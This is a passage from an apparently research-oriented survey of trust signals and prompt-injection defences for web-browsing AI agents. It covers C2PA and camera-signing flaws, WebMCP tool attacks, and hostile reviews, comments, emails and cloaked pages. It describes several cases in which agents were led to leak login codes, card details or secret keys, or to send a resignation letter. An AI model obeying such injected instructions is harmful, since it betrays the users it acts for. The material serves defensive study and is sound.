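C2PA allows parts of a file to lie outside the hash, for example so that someone can remove a location from a photograph without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture taken with a Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. An attacker could probably put an instruction into an excluded text field in the same way. The harness should therefore pass on only the parts that the hash covers, and treat even those as untrusted text. It should also treat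 titles and captions in the manifest as untrusted, because people can write anything in them.

### Nikon's camera and the revoked certificates

An honest signer can also make a faulty product. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that added content credentials. Nikon presented the function as protection against falsified and manipulated images.

Within days, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way around it, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes. He copied a raw image file from a camera without C2PA to the Z6III's memory card, then used the Z6III's multiple exposure mode to combine that image with a neutral one, such as a black frame. The Z6III signed the result as its own photograph, so Horshack did not have to break any cryptography. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying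 an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month, it told users by email that it would invalidate all certificates issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their images no longer proved anything. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports this.

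The date of the revocation is less certain. September fits the evidence better than November, the month Golaszewski and colleagues give. PetaPixel reported on 22 September that Horshack's images already failed when he made the software check for revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues also describe a test more than six months after the revocation. If Nikon had acted in November, that test would have taken place in May or later, but their paper is dated 23 April 2026.

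The false images still passed validation after the revocation because the available tools did not check for it by default. Existing users could also keep signing images as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's online service, according to PetaPixel. Nikon warns in its manual that such a camera still displays a revoked certificate as valid. In the later test by Golaszewski and colleagues, Adobe's validator accepted the signature on an AI-generated image and another certified validator rejected it, but neither reported the revocation.

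C2PA makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, partly to protect privacy, since an online query can reveal to the certificate's issuer which signer's work someone is examining. It also forbids the software that creates credentials from using downloadable lists of all revoked certificates, because the lists can be large. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the check is essential and that downloaded lists would protect privacy better. Developers should turn the check on when an agent is about to act on a file, and treat "skipped" or "no answer" as unresolved.

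Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses beyond revocation. An attacker can replace a file's time stamp with another undetected, because nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp. An image from the Arizona pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates, and C2PA acknowledges that a manifest without a time stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. Certification doesn't rule these problems out, because it relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine the source code.

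The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence or financial disclosures. Their demonstrations show that these failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Version 2.3 includes some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns.

### When the attacker shares the site's origin

A correct proof of origin can still be too coarse. WebMCP, a draft web standard, lets a page offer tools directly to an agent, such as a "check availability" function on a hotel site. The browser can record each tool's origin. But sites often load other companies' scripts for advertising or visitor statistics. Unlike an advertisement in a frame, these scripts run in the site's own origin, so any tools they offer have the same recorded origin as the site's own tools.

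*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that gives each script an unforgeable credential for every tool it registers. A script needs that credential to replace or remove the tool. With this defence, attacks in which one script tampered with another's tools fell from 20 successes in 20 attempts to none. However, a malicious advertising script could still register a new tool and receive a valid credential for it. The origin check could not reject the tool, because the script ran in the site's origin.

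The researchers then hid instructions in the descriptions of malicious tools or in the text the tools returned. An attack succeeded if the agent called the tool and the attacker received private data.

| Defence | Successes through descriptions | Successes through returned text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Labels, plus fixed rules that strip text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
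| Labels, plus a second agent that inspects text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Labels alone made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the labels raised the first figure from 69 to 71 by marking malicious tools as trusted, but a change of two cases is too small to support that explanation. The label on returned text is also flawed because the browser assigns it when a script registers the tool, before the text exists.

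The second agent, which could not call tools, did much better because it read what the tools contained. But in a further test, an attacker who knew its instructions and could learn from failed attempts got 15 of 16 malicious descriptions past it by moving the manipulation into the tool's name. The defence ran as a script on the page, so a version built into a browser might perform differently.

Deleting a malicious tool did not remove its influence on the agent. In a test with a fraudulent bank transfer, the browser deleted the tool after the agent had read its instructions and moved to another page. The attack still succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 80% without a defence, because the instructions remained in the agent's conversation history. The success rate fell to zero when the full system also withdrew trust from the text the tool had produced. A trust level therefore has to stay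 attached to the text after the agent leaves the page.

Lee and colleagues recommend that browsers record which script registered each tool, and that sites declare which of their scripts they trust. The browser cannot infer this trust from the scripts a site loads, because a site may load a script without trusting it to direct an agent.

### What a missing credential means

Many honest pages have no credential, so an agent should be slow to distrust one on that ground. A calculation with invented figures shows how little absence means when few people sign. Suppose that 2% of honest pages and 0.1% of hostile pages carry a valid credential. The likelihood ratio tells how strongly a finding favours honesty:

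- credential present: 2% ÷ 0.1% = 20
- credential absent: 98% ÷ 99.9% ≈ 0.98

An agent can update the odds that a page is honest by multiplying them by the ratio of how often honest and hostile pages carry credentials. Suppose it faces 9,000 honest pages and 1,000 hostile ones, so the odds start at 9 to 1. If 180 honest pages (2%) and one hostile page (0.1%) have credentials, the ratio is 20, and the odds for a page with credentials rise to 180 to 1. That leaves 8,820 honest and 999 hostile pages without credentials, or odds of about 8.8 to 1, so the probability that a page without them is honest falls only from 90% to 89.8%.

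The ratio of 20 holds only while few attackers sign their content. Once agents reward credentials, attackers have a reason to get them, and many credentials require only a phone or program that signs. If 2% of hostile pages also carried credentials, the ratio would be 1 and a credential would not be evidence of honesty. The signer's identity is more useful than the presence of a signature. A photograph signed with a key that the guesthouse has used for years is better evidence than one signed by an unknown program.

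### The case for wider signing

One argument for wider adoption is that a missing credential becomes informative when most honest publishers sign their pages. If 90% of honest pages carried credentials and hostile pages stayed at 0.1%, the ratio for absence would fall to 0.10. Of the 10,000 pages, 900 honest and 999 hostile ones would then lack a credential, so an unsigned page would be slightly more likely to be hostile than honest.

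Signatures could also attach reputation to an author instead of a domain. The seismologist whose page moved from a university to a free blogging service would keep her reputation if she signed with the same key in both places. Golaszewski and colleagues criticize C2PA, but they think combining it with reputation and fact-checking services would be useful.

But an agent that rejected every unsigned page in this example would lose 900 honest ones, a large share of them probably from small publishers. A newspaper can employ people to protect keys, renew certificates and sign each correction, but a guesthouse owner would depend on the company that supplies the website software. That company could automate the work, as hosting companies did with certificates for encrypted connections. Those certificates spread easily because software can check whether someone controls a domain, while checking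 a person's identity takes more effort and often requires documents.

Content credentials are more useful for anonymous photographers than for anonymous writers. C2PA is voluntary and aims to let people control what a credential reveals, so a phone can sign a photograph without naming its owner. That protects a witness who photographs police violence, and the signature is still useful evidence about the picture. Knowing which app signed a hotel review is much less useful, because the agent needs information about the guest that an anonymous reviewer wants to withhold.

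A guest could instead sign every review with the same key under a pseudonym and gradually build a record. But the key would link those reviews, so one careless detail could identify the author of all of them. Different keys also wouldn't show that reviews came from different people, because one person can create several keys as easily as several accounts. A booking site could confirm that each reviewer paid for a stay and sign that statement without publishing the guest's name. The agent would have to trust the booking site, but it could give the review some weight without knowing who wrote it.

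## Other people's text and compromised pages on reputable sites

The booking site in the Lisbon example could do well on every signal described so far. An administrator could put it on an allowlist, raters could score it highly, and its certificate proves that its pages come from its own domain. Yet any guest can add a paragraph to one of those pages. Text or media that a site's visitors contribute, such as comments, reviews and posts, is called user-generated content. An agent that gives this content the site's trust level is trusting contributors whose reliability nobody has assessed.

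### The argument from mixed authorship

The case against giving a site's trust level to everything on its pages has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust signals attach to a domain.
2. The domain shows text that its owner does not vouch for.
3. The agent receives the page without reliable marks of who wrote what.
4. Therefore, the agent cannot pass the domain's trust level on to a particular piece of text.

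Most trust signals in use apply to a whole domain or host. A few are narrower, such as search filters that can select a single path and content credentials, which each cover a single file. But a filter that selects one hotel's page still includes the reviews at the bottom, and agents may not read content credentials at all.

Sites display text their owners don't vouch for, such as user reviews. A booking site that deletes fake reviews and bans abusive accounts does seem to vouch, at least a little, for the reviews it leaves up, and this moderation lowers the risk. But moderators mostly look for things that harm human readers, such as spam, insults and fraud. They may mistake an instruction to an AI agent for a joke or a stray line.

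The harmful instructions may also be on a different site from the post an agent first reads. For *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote Reddit posts that only sent agents to another website, which contained the harmful instructions. They point out that this helps an attacker's posts escape detection and bans. Moderation also takes time, and an agent may read a comment minutes after someone posts it.

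Whether the agent can tell who wrote what depends on the harness. A converted page may still contain a reviewer's name and the date, which a model can read. But a reviewer can end a review with a line that, in plain text, looks like a notice from the booking site. The browser's DOM often keeps each review in its own part of the tree, which a developer could use to hide reviews from the model. The third premise is therefore the easiest of the three for developers to change.

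A domain's high trust level is still evidence about the text its owner wrote, and perhaps about how quickly the owner removes attacks, but not about text that other people add to the site.

### Comments, reviews and posts

An attacker can steer what a web agent does in the browser through text in a review, post, seller listing, advertisement or embedded item. *Prismata* (2026) calls this problem cross-site prompting, according to the summary in Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*.

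In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that an attacker could control Perplexity's Comet through a Reddit comment. Chaikin and Sahib describe the demonstration in *Agentic Browser Security*. The comment was behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the page and asked for a summary, Comet gave part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the comment's instructions. It found the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code and read the code in the user's Gmail. It then posted the address and code as a reply to the comment, which was enough for the attacker to take over the Perplexity account.

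Every site in this chain was reputable. An allowlist containing Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail would have permitted almost every step, including the leak, because the stolen data went to Reddit. The only odd address was Perplexity's domain name with an extra full stop at the end, which got around the user's existing login. An allowlist that required an exact host match might have blocked it.

A single demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would have worked. Perplexity introduced a first fix within two days, but it was incomplete. Brave's tests on 13 August suggested that the problem was fixed, but after publishing on 20 August, Brave learned that it was not fully fixed. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) later reported related weaknesses in Comet and in Fellou, another AI browser.

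Li and colleagues tested whether using a reputable site helps the attack. They built a realistic product website for a fictional refrigerator, with a credit card form, and wrote Reddit posts that sent agents to it. Their main target was Anthropic's Computer Use, which lets Claude operate a computer. They cite its October 2024 release, which came with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Li and colleagues found that the agent gave away the user's card number and address in all ten trials when it started from a Reddit post, but in none of ten when they gave it the link to the malicious site directly. They conclude that the attack relies on the trust agents place in established platforms.

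The difference is too large to be chance, but the comparison changed the message as well as the source. The Reddit post included a message that the agent had to visit the site to fulfil the user's request, which the direct link lacked. The researchers could have separated the effect of this message from that of Reddit's reputation by putting the same post on an unknown forum.

The simplest posts worked best, with no images and little justification. Similar posts led the agent to download and run an unknown file, and to send fraudulent emails from the user's account, in ten out of ten trials each. Current models may do much better than this early product. An allowlist would also have helped, because the harness would have opened Reddit but blocked the unknown shop, as long as it checked the second address too. Li and colleagues recommend allowlists and checks on redirects.

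*WASP*, a benchmark that Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, covers more cases. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes its design. The benchmark uses simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code and report problems. The user asks for something harmless, such as a comment or an upvote, while a forum post or problem report contains the hostile text. There are 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on Reddit.

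Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, and *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports a lowest rate of 16% for any agent. But the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), some of the hostile text appears only after the agent clicks a link, so an agent may likewise seem to resist an attack that was just too much work to follow. The researchers therefore added an easier goal, which only requires the agent to click a link to an outside website.

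Later results vary. In *Optimizing Agent Planning*, attacks on an agent without special defences succeeded in 36.1% to 61.1% of the Reddit cases and 14.6% to 29.2% of the GitLab cases, depending on the model. *ceLLMate* (2025) criticises the benchmark because its fixed attacks seldom succeed completely and models are getting better at resisting them. Both can be right, since success depends on the model and the software around it, and for the same reason none of these rates is a general failure rate for agents.

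*ceLLMate* tests a stronger attacker with scripts that act as an agent already under the attacker's control. One script tried to create a deploy token, a credential that gives access to a project on GitLab. A domain check would not detect such an attack, because the user sends the agent to GitLab, the hostile text is on GitLab, and the agent creates the token there.

### Hosted files, advertisements and syndicated text

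Preprint servers, code repositories and document services let strangers publish whole files under a well-known domain. The domain can make a file look more credible than it is. For example, a paper on a preprint server may not have gone through peer review.

Li and colleagues tested whether PaperQA, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, would retrieve a planted document. They built a database of more than 10,000 documents with chemical procedures. The planted one was presented as the best procedure for a certain chemical but contained harmful changes. When asked for the best procedure, PaperQA retrieved it in all 100 trials. The researchers had put it into the database themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a real repository would have accepted it.

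Chen and colleagues' search experiments left out attackers who control a real university's domain, but an attacker doesn't need that control if the university lets outsiders upload documents there.

Code is riskier than text because an agent may run it. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, the user's tasks include copying a project from GitHub and installing a Python package. The agent looks for guidance on a Reddit forum where an attacker can post. A hostile post could send the agent to the attacker's project on GitHub instead. A developer who allows both Reddit and GitHub would let in both the instruction and the download.

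Webmail has the same problem, since the provider's domain shows messages from anyone who knows the user's address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. A model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI has since trained the agent against the attacks it found, but doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

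Advertisements in frames are easier to deal with, because the frame usually has its own origin. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which a separate check determines which origins are relevant to the task, and the model receives no frames from other origins. This would exclude a banner beside the Lisbon hotel's room prices, but not a sponsored listing that the booking site serves from its own origin. Parker's team prioritises social media posts and advertisements when testing defences, because attacks there can reach many users.

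Syndicated text is text that one site takes from another, such as hotel descriptions from a supplier's data feed. The site's owner has chosen the supplier but may never have read the descriptions. Nikolić and colleagues therefore count listings from outside sources as untrusted. In his text/plain post, Lawrence also lists snippets from other websites among the untrusted content on "known good" sites.

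Syndication can also make one source look like several, since a supplier's false sentence about the guesthouse may appear on five reputable travel sites.

### Break-ins and abandoned subdomains

On an uncompromised site, the owner at least controls the prices, the rules and the payment form. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password can change those too. The address, the certificate and the site's place on allowlists stay the same, and its reputation score may not change until somebody notices the break-in. If the site signs its pages automatically, its software may sign the intruder's changes.

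Separating the owner's text from everyone else's doesn't help against an intruder who writes in the owner's place. Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest owner for this reason. They defend the assumption by citing a figure that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with strong reasons not to compromise their own content. This is a good reason to trust the owners, but a weaker reason to think intruders won't alter their sites. They also leave out cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets a visitor's text run as code and rewrite other parts of the page.

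An attacker can take over a subdomain without a break-in. Suppose the transport company that owns `example.net` once ran a competition at `summer.example.net`, hosted on an outside service. The company cancelled the service but forgot to delete the DNS record that points the subdomain there. If the service lets new customers claim unused names, an attacker can claim this one and publish anything there. The attacker can also get a valid certificate, because they control the host.

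An allowlist entry for `*.example.net` matches the attacker's page, and the root domain's score also applies to it. Unlike the former owner of an expired domain, the company still runs its main site and may not notice the change for months. Listing exact hosts reduces the risk here too.

### Pages that change when an agent visits

Cloaking means sending different pages to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) explains how a server could recognise an agent. Some agents declare themselves, and others leave traces of automation software, connect from a data centre or fill in forms faster than a person could. The server can then send a hostile page to the agent and a harmless one to people and known security crawlers.

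Zychlinski tested this on a small internal documentation site for programmers. Ordinary visitors saw the documentation, while agents saw a request to identify themselves with a secret key from the user's computer. The attack worked on Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

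A cloaked site can show a harmless page to the crawler or human reviewer that rates it and a harmful one to agents, so its trust level is based on a page that agents never see. Someone who breaks into a respected site could also show the altered page only to agents, so that neither the owner nor regular visitors would notice.

*Whose Agent Are You?* reports that some websites defend against unauthorised copying by serving misleading content to bots they detect. These sites are not attacking the bot's user, but an agent that is only looking up a room price could receive the same content and report a false price.

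Zychlinski suggests that security services catch cloaking by running crawlers that imitate different kinds of visitors. A harness could do something similar by loading the page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the results. But prices and advertisements change between visits, so many of the differences would have nothing to do with cloaking.

### Injections on the live web

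Researchers staged all the attacks described so far. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for injections that other people had already put on the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches, some of them in groups, to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

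| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outsiders whose content the site hosts, such as job advertisers | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Visitors, in comments and posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Operators added about 81% of the injections, which seems to count against the worry about strangers' text. But one operator can put the same line on thousands of pages. Counted by host, someone other than the operator added the text in 106 of 285 cases, or 37%. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page, so an agent that receives only the page's text would not see them. The operators' share may also include some break-ins, since an intruder's text would look like the operator's.

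Many of the injections were not attacks on users. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services and sorted the combined 15,387 injections by aim, placing some in more than one group. About 8,900 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, about 3,100 to detect bots, and about 1,500 to promote a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's instructions.

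Some injections were in the data that social and messaging platforms use to build link previews. If someone shares a link to an obscure page containing such an injection, the injected text can appear on a reputable platform, where an agent may read it without opening the page.

Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and highest between ranks 100,000 and one million. But job boards, shopping sites and web hosts had elevated rates even at some of the more popular ranks. Outsiders publish much of the content on such sites, which fits the argument from mixed authorship, although operators may have added some of these injections themselves.

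The injections also seem to last. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of most of the affected pages, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. This figure probably overstates how long a typical injection survives, because a comment that a moderator deleted within a week would seldom appear in the October archive. In January 2026, the researchers reopened the pages with injections in ordinary page elements and found that about a third of those injections were gone.

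Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models, including members of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT families, to summarise the pages they came from. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code or a structured snapshot. The rate for the smallest models reached 8.0% on plain text. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

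The higher rate for plain text supports the third premise, because conversion to text removes signs that a passage is hidden from visitors. But part of the difference arose because the HTML was too long for some models, which failed in 20.3% of the HTML runs before they could follow any instructions. The test also covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with tools would have taken a harmful action.

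Google ran a similar search on several monthly archives and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners, and it saw few advanced attacks. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

Both searches miss a lot. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, which excludes most social media, where strangers write nearly everything. Searches for known phrases miss unusual wording and text in images, and a crawler misses pages that sites show only to agents. Both searches would also miss forged authority and faked consensus, which can mislead an agent without using commands.

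### Why a site's average is misleading

Eight pages in a million is a low rate, but a similar average for a reputable site can hide a much higher rate in the text its users wrote. A developer who trusts the whole site because of that average could miss this risk. In an invented example, the site's owner wrote 90% of its passages, and one in a million of those is hostile, perhaps because of a break-in. Users wrote the other 10%, and one in ten thousand of those is hostile.

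- owner's text: 0.9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000009
- users' text: 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001
- whole site: 0.0000009 + 0.00001 = 0.0000109

About 1.1 in 100,000 passages on the site are hostile. Users wrote a tenth of the text but supply about 92% of the hostile passages (0.00001 ÷ 0.0000109). A single grade for the whole site therefore overstates the risk of the owner's text by a factor of about 11 and understates the risk of the users' text by a factor of about nine.

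Moderation would help a lot. If moderators deleted nine out of ten hostile passages by users, the site's rate of hostile text would fall to about 0.19 in 100,000. But users would still supply more than half of the hostile text that remained, and their text would still be ten times as likely to be hostile as the owner's.

Attackers also choose where to put hostile passages, so the site's average can understate how often agents meet them. Suppose the site has ten million passages. About 109 are hostile, and users wrote 100 of those. If the hostile passages were scattered at random, an agent that opens pages of 50 passages would meet one on about one page in 1,800. Now suppose an attacker puts one of the 100 hostile reviews on each of the 100 hotel pages that agents open most, and these pages receive a fifth of agents' visits. One visit in five then exposes the agent to a hostile review, although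 the site's average has not changed.

An attacker can guess which pages to target, because many users ask for similar things and search engines send the users' agents to the same few results. Li and colleagues chose an obscure product for their experiment so that their posts could reach agents without disturbing real users. They note that a determined attacker could post on busy forums instead.

Trust levels can also change which sites attackers target. If agents become less careful on an approved site, posting a review there becomes more useful to an attacker than setting up a page on a new domain. An attack rate measured before the site was approved may then be too low.

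Measurements from a web archive have the same weakness as the average in the example, because they count each page once, however many agents read it. To estimate the risk agents face in practice, researchers would have to record which pages agents open and count a page each time an agent opens it.

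## Telling the site owner's text from everyone else's

A developer who can't trust a whole page can still try to trust part of it. On the Lisbon booking page, the site owner vouches for the cancellation rules but only displays the guests' reviews. Security researchers call the line between these two kinds of content a trust boundary. If the harness can locate this boundary, it can show the agent the site's own text and handle the rest more carefully.

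### Why origins draw the wrong line

Parts of a page that belong together can also come from different origins. Many sites load their own photographs from a separate image server, and some put a payment company's card form in a frame. A harness that dropped everything from other origins would remove the card form but keep the hostile review, because the review comes from the site's own origin.

Researchers therefore define the boundary by who controls the content, though they disagree on the details. For Nikolić and colleagues, the test is whether the site owner can vouch for the content. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* classes content as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what is displayed. For example, Nikolić and colleagues leave a hotel's average rating visible because the booking site calculates it, but the rating is user-generated under the second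 definition because guests change it by posting reviews.

The second definition is easier to apply consistently because it depends on a fact rather than a judgement. But it also covers many pieces of text too short to carry an instruction. SA-CUA, the system that uses this definition, therefore shows the agent text that fits one of 24 patterns, such as a price, date or rating, unless neighbouring items could combine with it to form a message.

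*Prismata* divides content into four classes, by whether it comes from the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, or outside sources such as advertisers. The Lisbon page has one author in each class. An agent cancelling a booking needs only the developer's content, while one choosing a room also needs the guests' reviews but not the advertisements.

### Masking the hotel page

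Nikolić and colleagues' method, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), hides the content that the owner can't vouch for before the agent sees the page. On Booking.com, this includes the hotels' names, descriptions and photographs, because property owners supply them. With an invented hotel, the Lisbon page might look like this:

| Part of the page | What a person sees | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
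| Price filter | Up to €150 | Up to €150 |
| Hotel name | Pensão Aurora | id: hotel-name:1 |
| Room description | Peaceful double room | id: description:1 |
| Guest review | Lovely, but the bar below shuts at 3 | id: review:1 |
| Booking button | Reserve | Reserve |

The method works as follows:

1. The site's owner marks each untrusted element in the page's code and gives it a readable name, such as "review".
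2. When the page loads, a script replaces each marked element with a numbered placeholder. It does the same for elements that appear later.
3. The agent uses the visible controls to set the dates and the price limit, and opens a hotel's page.
4. To find out about noise, the agent sends a question to a second, isolated model. It names one placeholder, asks "Does this guest report noise at night?" and specifies the form of the answer, here a choice between "yes", "no" and "not mentioned".
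5. The isolated model reads that one review and answers. The software passes the answer to the agent only if it has the specified form, and withholds the isolated model's reasoning.
6. The agent repeats the question for other reviews, compares the hotels and books one.

The isolated model can answer only with yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or a choice from a list. The agent has to set a range for numbers and can list at most ten options. The agent can ask about each element at most five times per task, which stops it from extracting hidden text letter by letter.

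Some tasks need free text. For example, the agent can book the hotel without reading its name but can't then tell the user which one it chose. After the agent declares a task unsolvable, the software offers it a version of the isolated model that can return text. The user sees the question, the original content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer. SA-CUA avoids the approval step in the hotel example because its software can put a hidden value into the reply to the user without showing it to the agent.

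### What masking cost in tests

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a webmail service, a shop and a travel booking site, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks required information from untrusted content. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did all the tasks three times. Masking did not noticeably reduce their success, but it raised the typical cost per task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the group of tasks. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to look through.

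The researchers had designed these sites with clear labels, so they also tested the method on GitLab, which they labelled by hand. They used 41 task templates from an existing benchmark. The agents solved most tasks but gave up on four templates that required free text, such as the name of a project's most active contributor. When the isolated model could return text with the user's approval, the agents did as well as without masking.

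None of these tasks included an attack. For a separate security test, the researchers used the 12 GitLab goals from WASP, the prompt injection benchmark. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. The agent could originally comment on a problem report without reading it, but in the new version it had to check whether the report mentioned critical data loss and choose its comment accordingly. The researchers also disguised the injected instructions better and had a second model rewrite some of them after failed attempts.

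The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence, 8% with a warning in its prompt, and never with masking. The masking result follows from the design, since the agent did not see the attacker's text. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if it achieved one of the attacker's 12 goals, such as deleting a project. It would not have counted an attack that made the isolated model give the wrong answer about data loss, and so made the agent post the wrong comment.

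### Finding the boundary without the owner's help

Hardly any site labels its content for this purpose. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to label GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, but nobody will do that for every website, so they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rules from the page's structure.

The model must not read the page's text while it does this, or an attacker could tell it what to trust. The software first replaces all text with its length, so a hostile title becomes "[text:length:79]". It keeps the tags and the class names, which are labels programmers give to parts of a page, such as "post-content". The model also gets a short description of the site, which may include the fact that property owners write the listings. It proposes rules and then has two more rounds to add any it missed.

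The researchers compared the result with their own labels, counting types of element instead of individual elements. The percentages below are shares of all the types that either the researchers or the model marked as untrusted.

| Site | Correctly hidden | Hidden unnecessarily | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
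| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that counts both kinds of error equally. Using the shares in the table, it is twice the first column divided by the sum of that doubled figure, the second column and the third column. For Booking.com, this gives 156.8 ÷ 178.4, or 0.879.

Hiding a button by mistake makes the agent less useful, but missing a type of element is much worse for security because it exposes the agent to whatever an attacker puts there. On GitLab, the model missed about a tenth of the types it should have hidden (8.5 ÷ 80.9), and each missed type can appear many times on a page.

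SA-CUA reverses the default for this reason. It starts with a fully masked screen and reveals only the regions that a rule identifies as the operator's, so any region no rule covers stays hidden. A model proposes these rules from a tree without text, and a later check against the real text can remove a rule but not add one.

The researchers report that, with the model Qwen3.8-27B, UCM's labelling method missed 44.1% of untrusted free text, while their own missed none. UCM's result here is far worse than Nikolić and colleagues' own results, but the model and the measure were different, and the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. The comparison still suggests that UCM's automatic labelling depends heavily on the model.

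*Prismata* lets its labelling model read a page's text one level at a time, starting from the top of the page's element tree. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews" or a class name such as "review-card", it labels everything below as user content without showing that content to the model. A separate check determines whether the task needs each button or link, using only that element and the elements that enclose it.

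The researchers examined 5,664 pages to measure how often an attacker's text could still influence these decisions. They found 90,408 paths through the pages' trees that led to untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) contained something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no warning sign before the attacker's text. All but 15 of the 94 were ordinary links, and the rest were buttons, input fields and similar controls. Language models did the labelling, so their mistakes affect these counts.

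In tests with pop-ups that tried to lure the agent to a malicious website, *Prismata* reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with *Prismata*, down from 29.9% without it.

### Honest owners and correct labels

UCM's guarantee that hidden instructions can't reach the agent holds only if the site's owner is honest, every label is correct and nobody has broken into the site. Some sites can meet these conditions more easily than others.

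The booking site has a reputation to protect and little reason to attack its customers' agents. The small guesthouse with its own website is harder to assess. Its owner wrote every word on the page, so there would be nothing to mask, but the agent still doesn't know whether the owner is honest. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their method on a list of trusted domains and weaker defences elsewhere. SA-CUA also requires the user to list trusted domains and email contacts in advance. Masking therefore makes an allowlist safer to use but doesn't help a developer decide what belongs on it.

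To test the second condition, Nikolić and colleagues deliberately marked the problem description, which contained the attacks, as trusted. The attacks' success rate rose from zero to 6%, plus or minus 5 percentage points. This is close to the 8% for the prompt warning alone, and the agent's instructions under UCM contained a similar warning. Mislabelling that one element left the user roughly back to relying on the model's caution.

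A break-in defeats the third condition, however good the labels are.

### False answers in the right form

Restricting answers to fixed types blocks instructions because an answer such as "no" or "4" can't contain an instruction to open a web address. But the software checks only the answer's form, so a false answer can still pass.

The agent may receive the same "no" for two reasons. A fake guest may have written that the hotel is silent at night, and the isolated model correctly reports that the review mentions no noise. Or the review may contain an instruction that makes the isolated model answer "no" whatever the rest of the review says.

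Asking about each review separately limits the damage a hostile review can do. Suppose 14 guests report noise and six report a quiet night. If the isolated model read all 20 reviews at once, one hostile review could make it report that everybody slept well. If it reads them separately, a hostile review can change only the answer about itself. An attacker would have to add nine fake reviews to create a majority for quiet, 15 to 14, which is more work but still easy for someone who can create accounts freely. *Prismata* treats fake reviews as out of scope and calls them a problem for the site's moderators.

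A single answer matters more when the agent uses it to choose between items. Suppose the user asks the agent to book Pensão Aurora. The agent gets only placeholders, so it queries the isolated model about each listing in turn, "Is this hotel called Pensão Aurora?", and stops at the first "yes". If the name on an attacker's listing manipulates the isolated model into returning "yes", the agent books the attacker's room.

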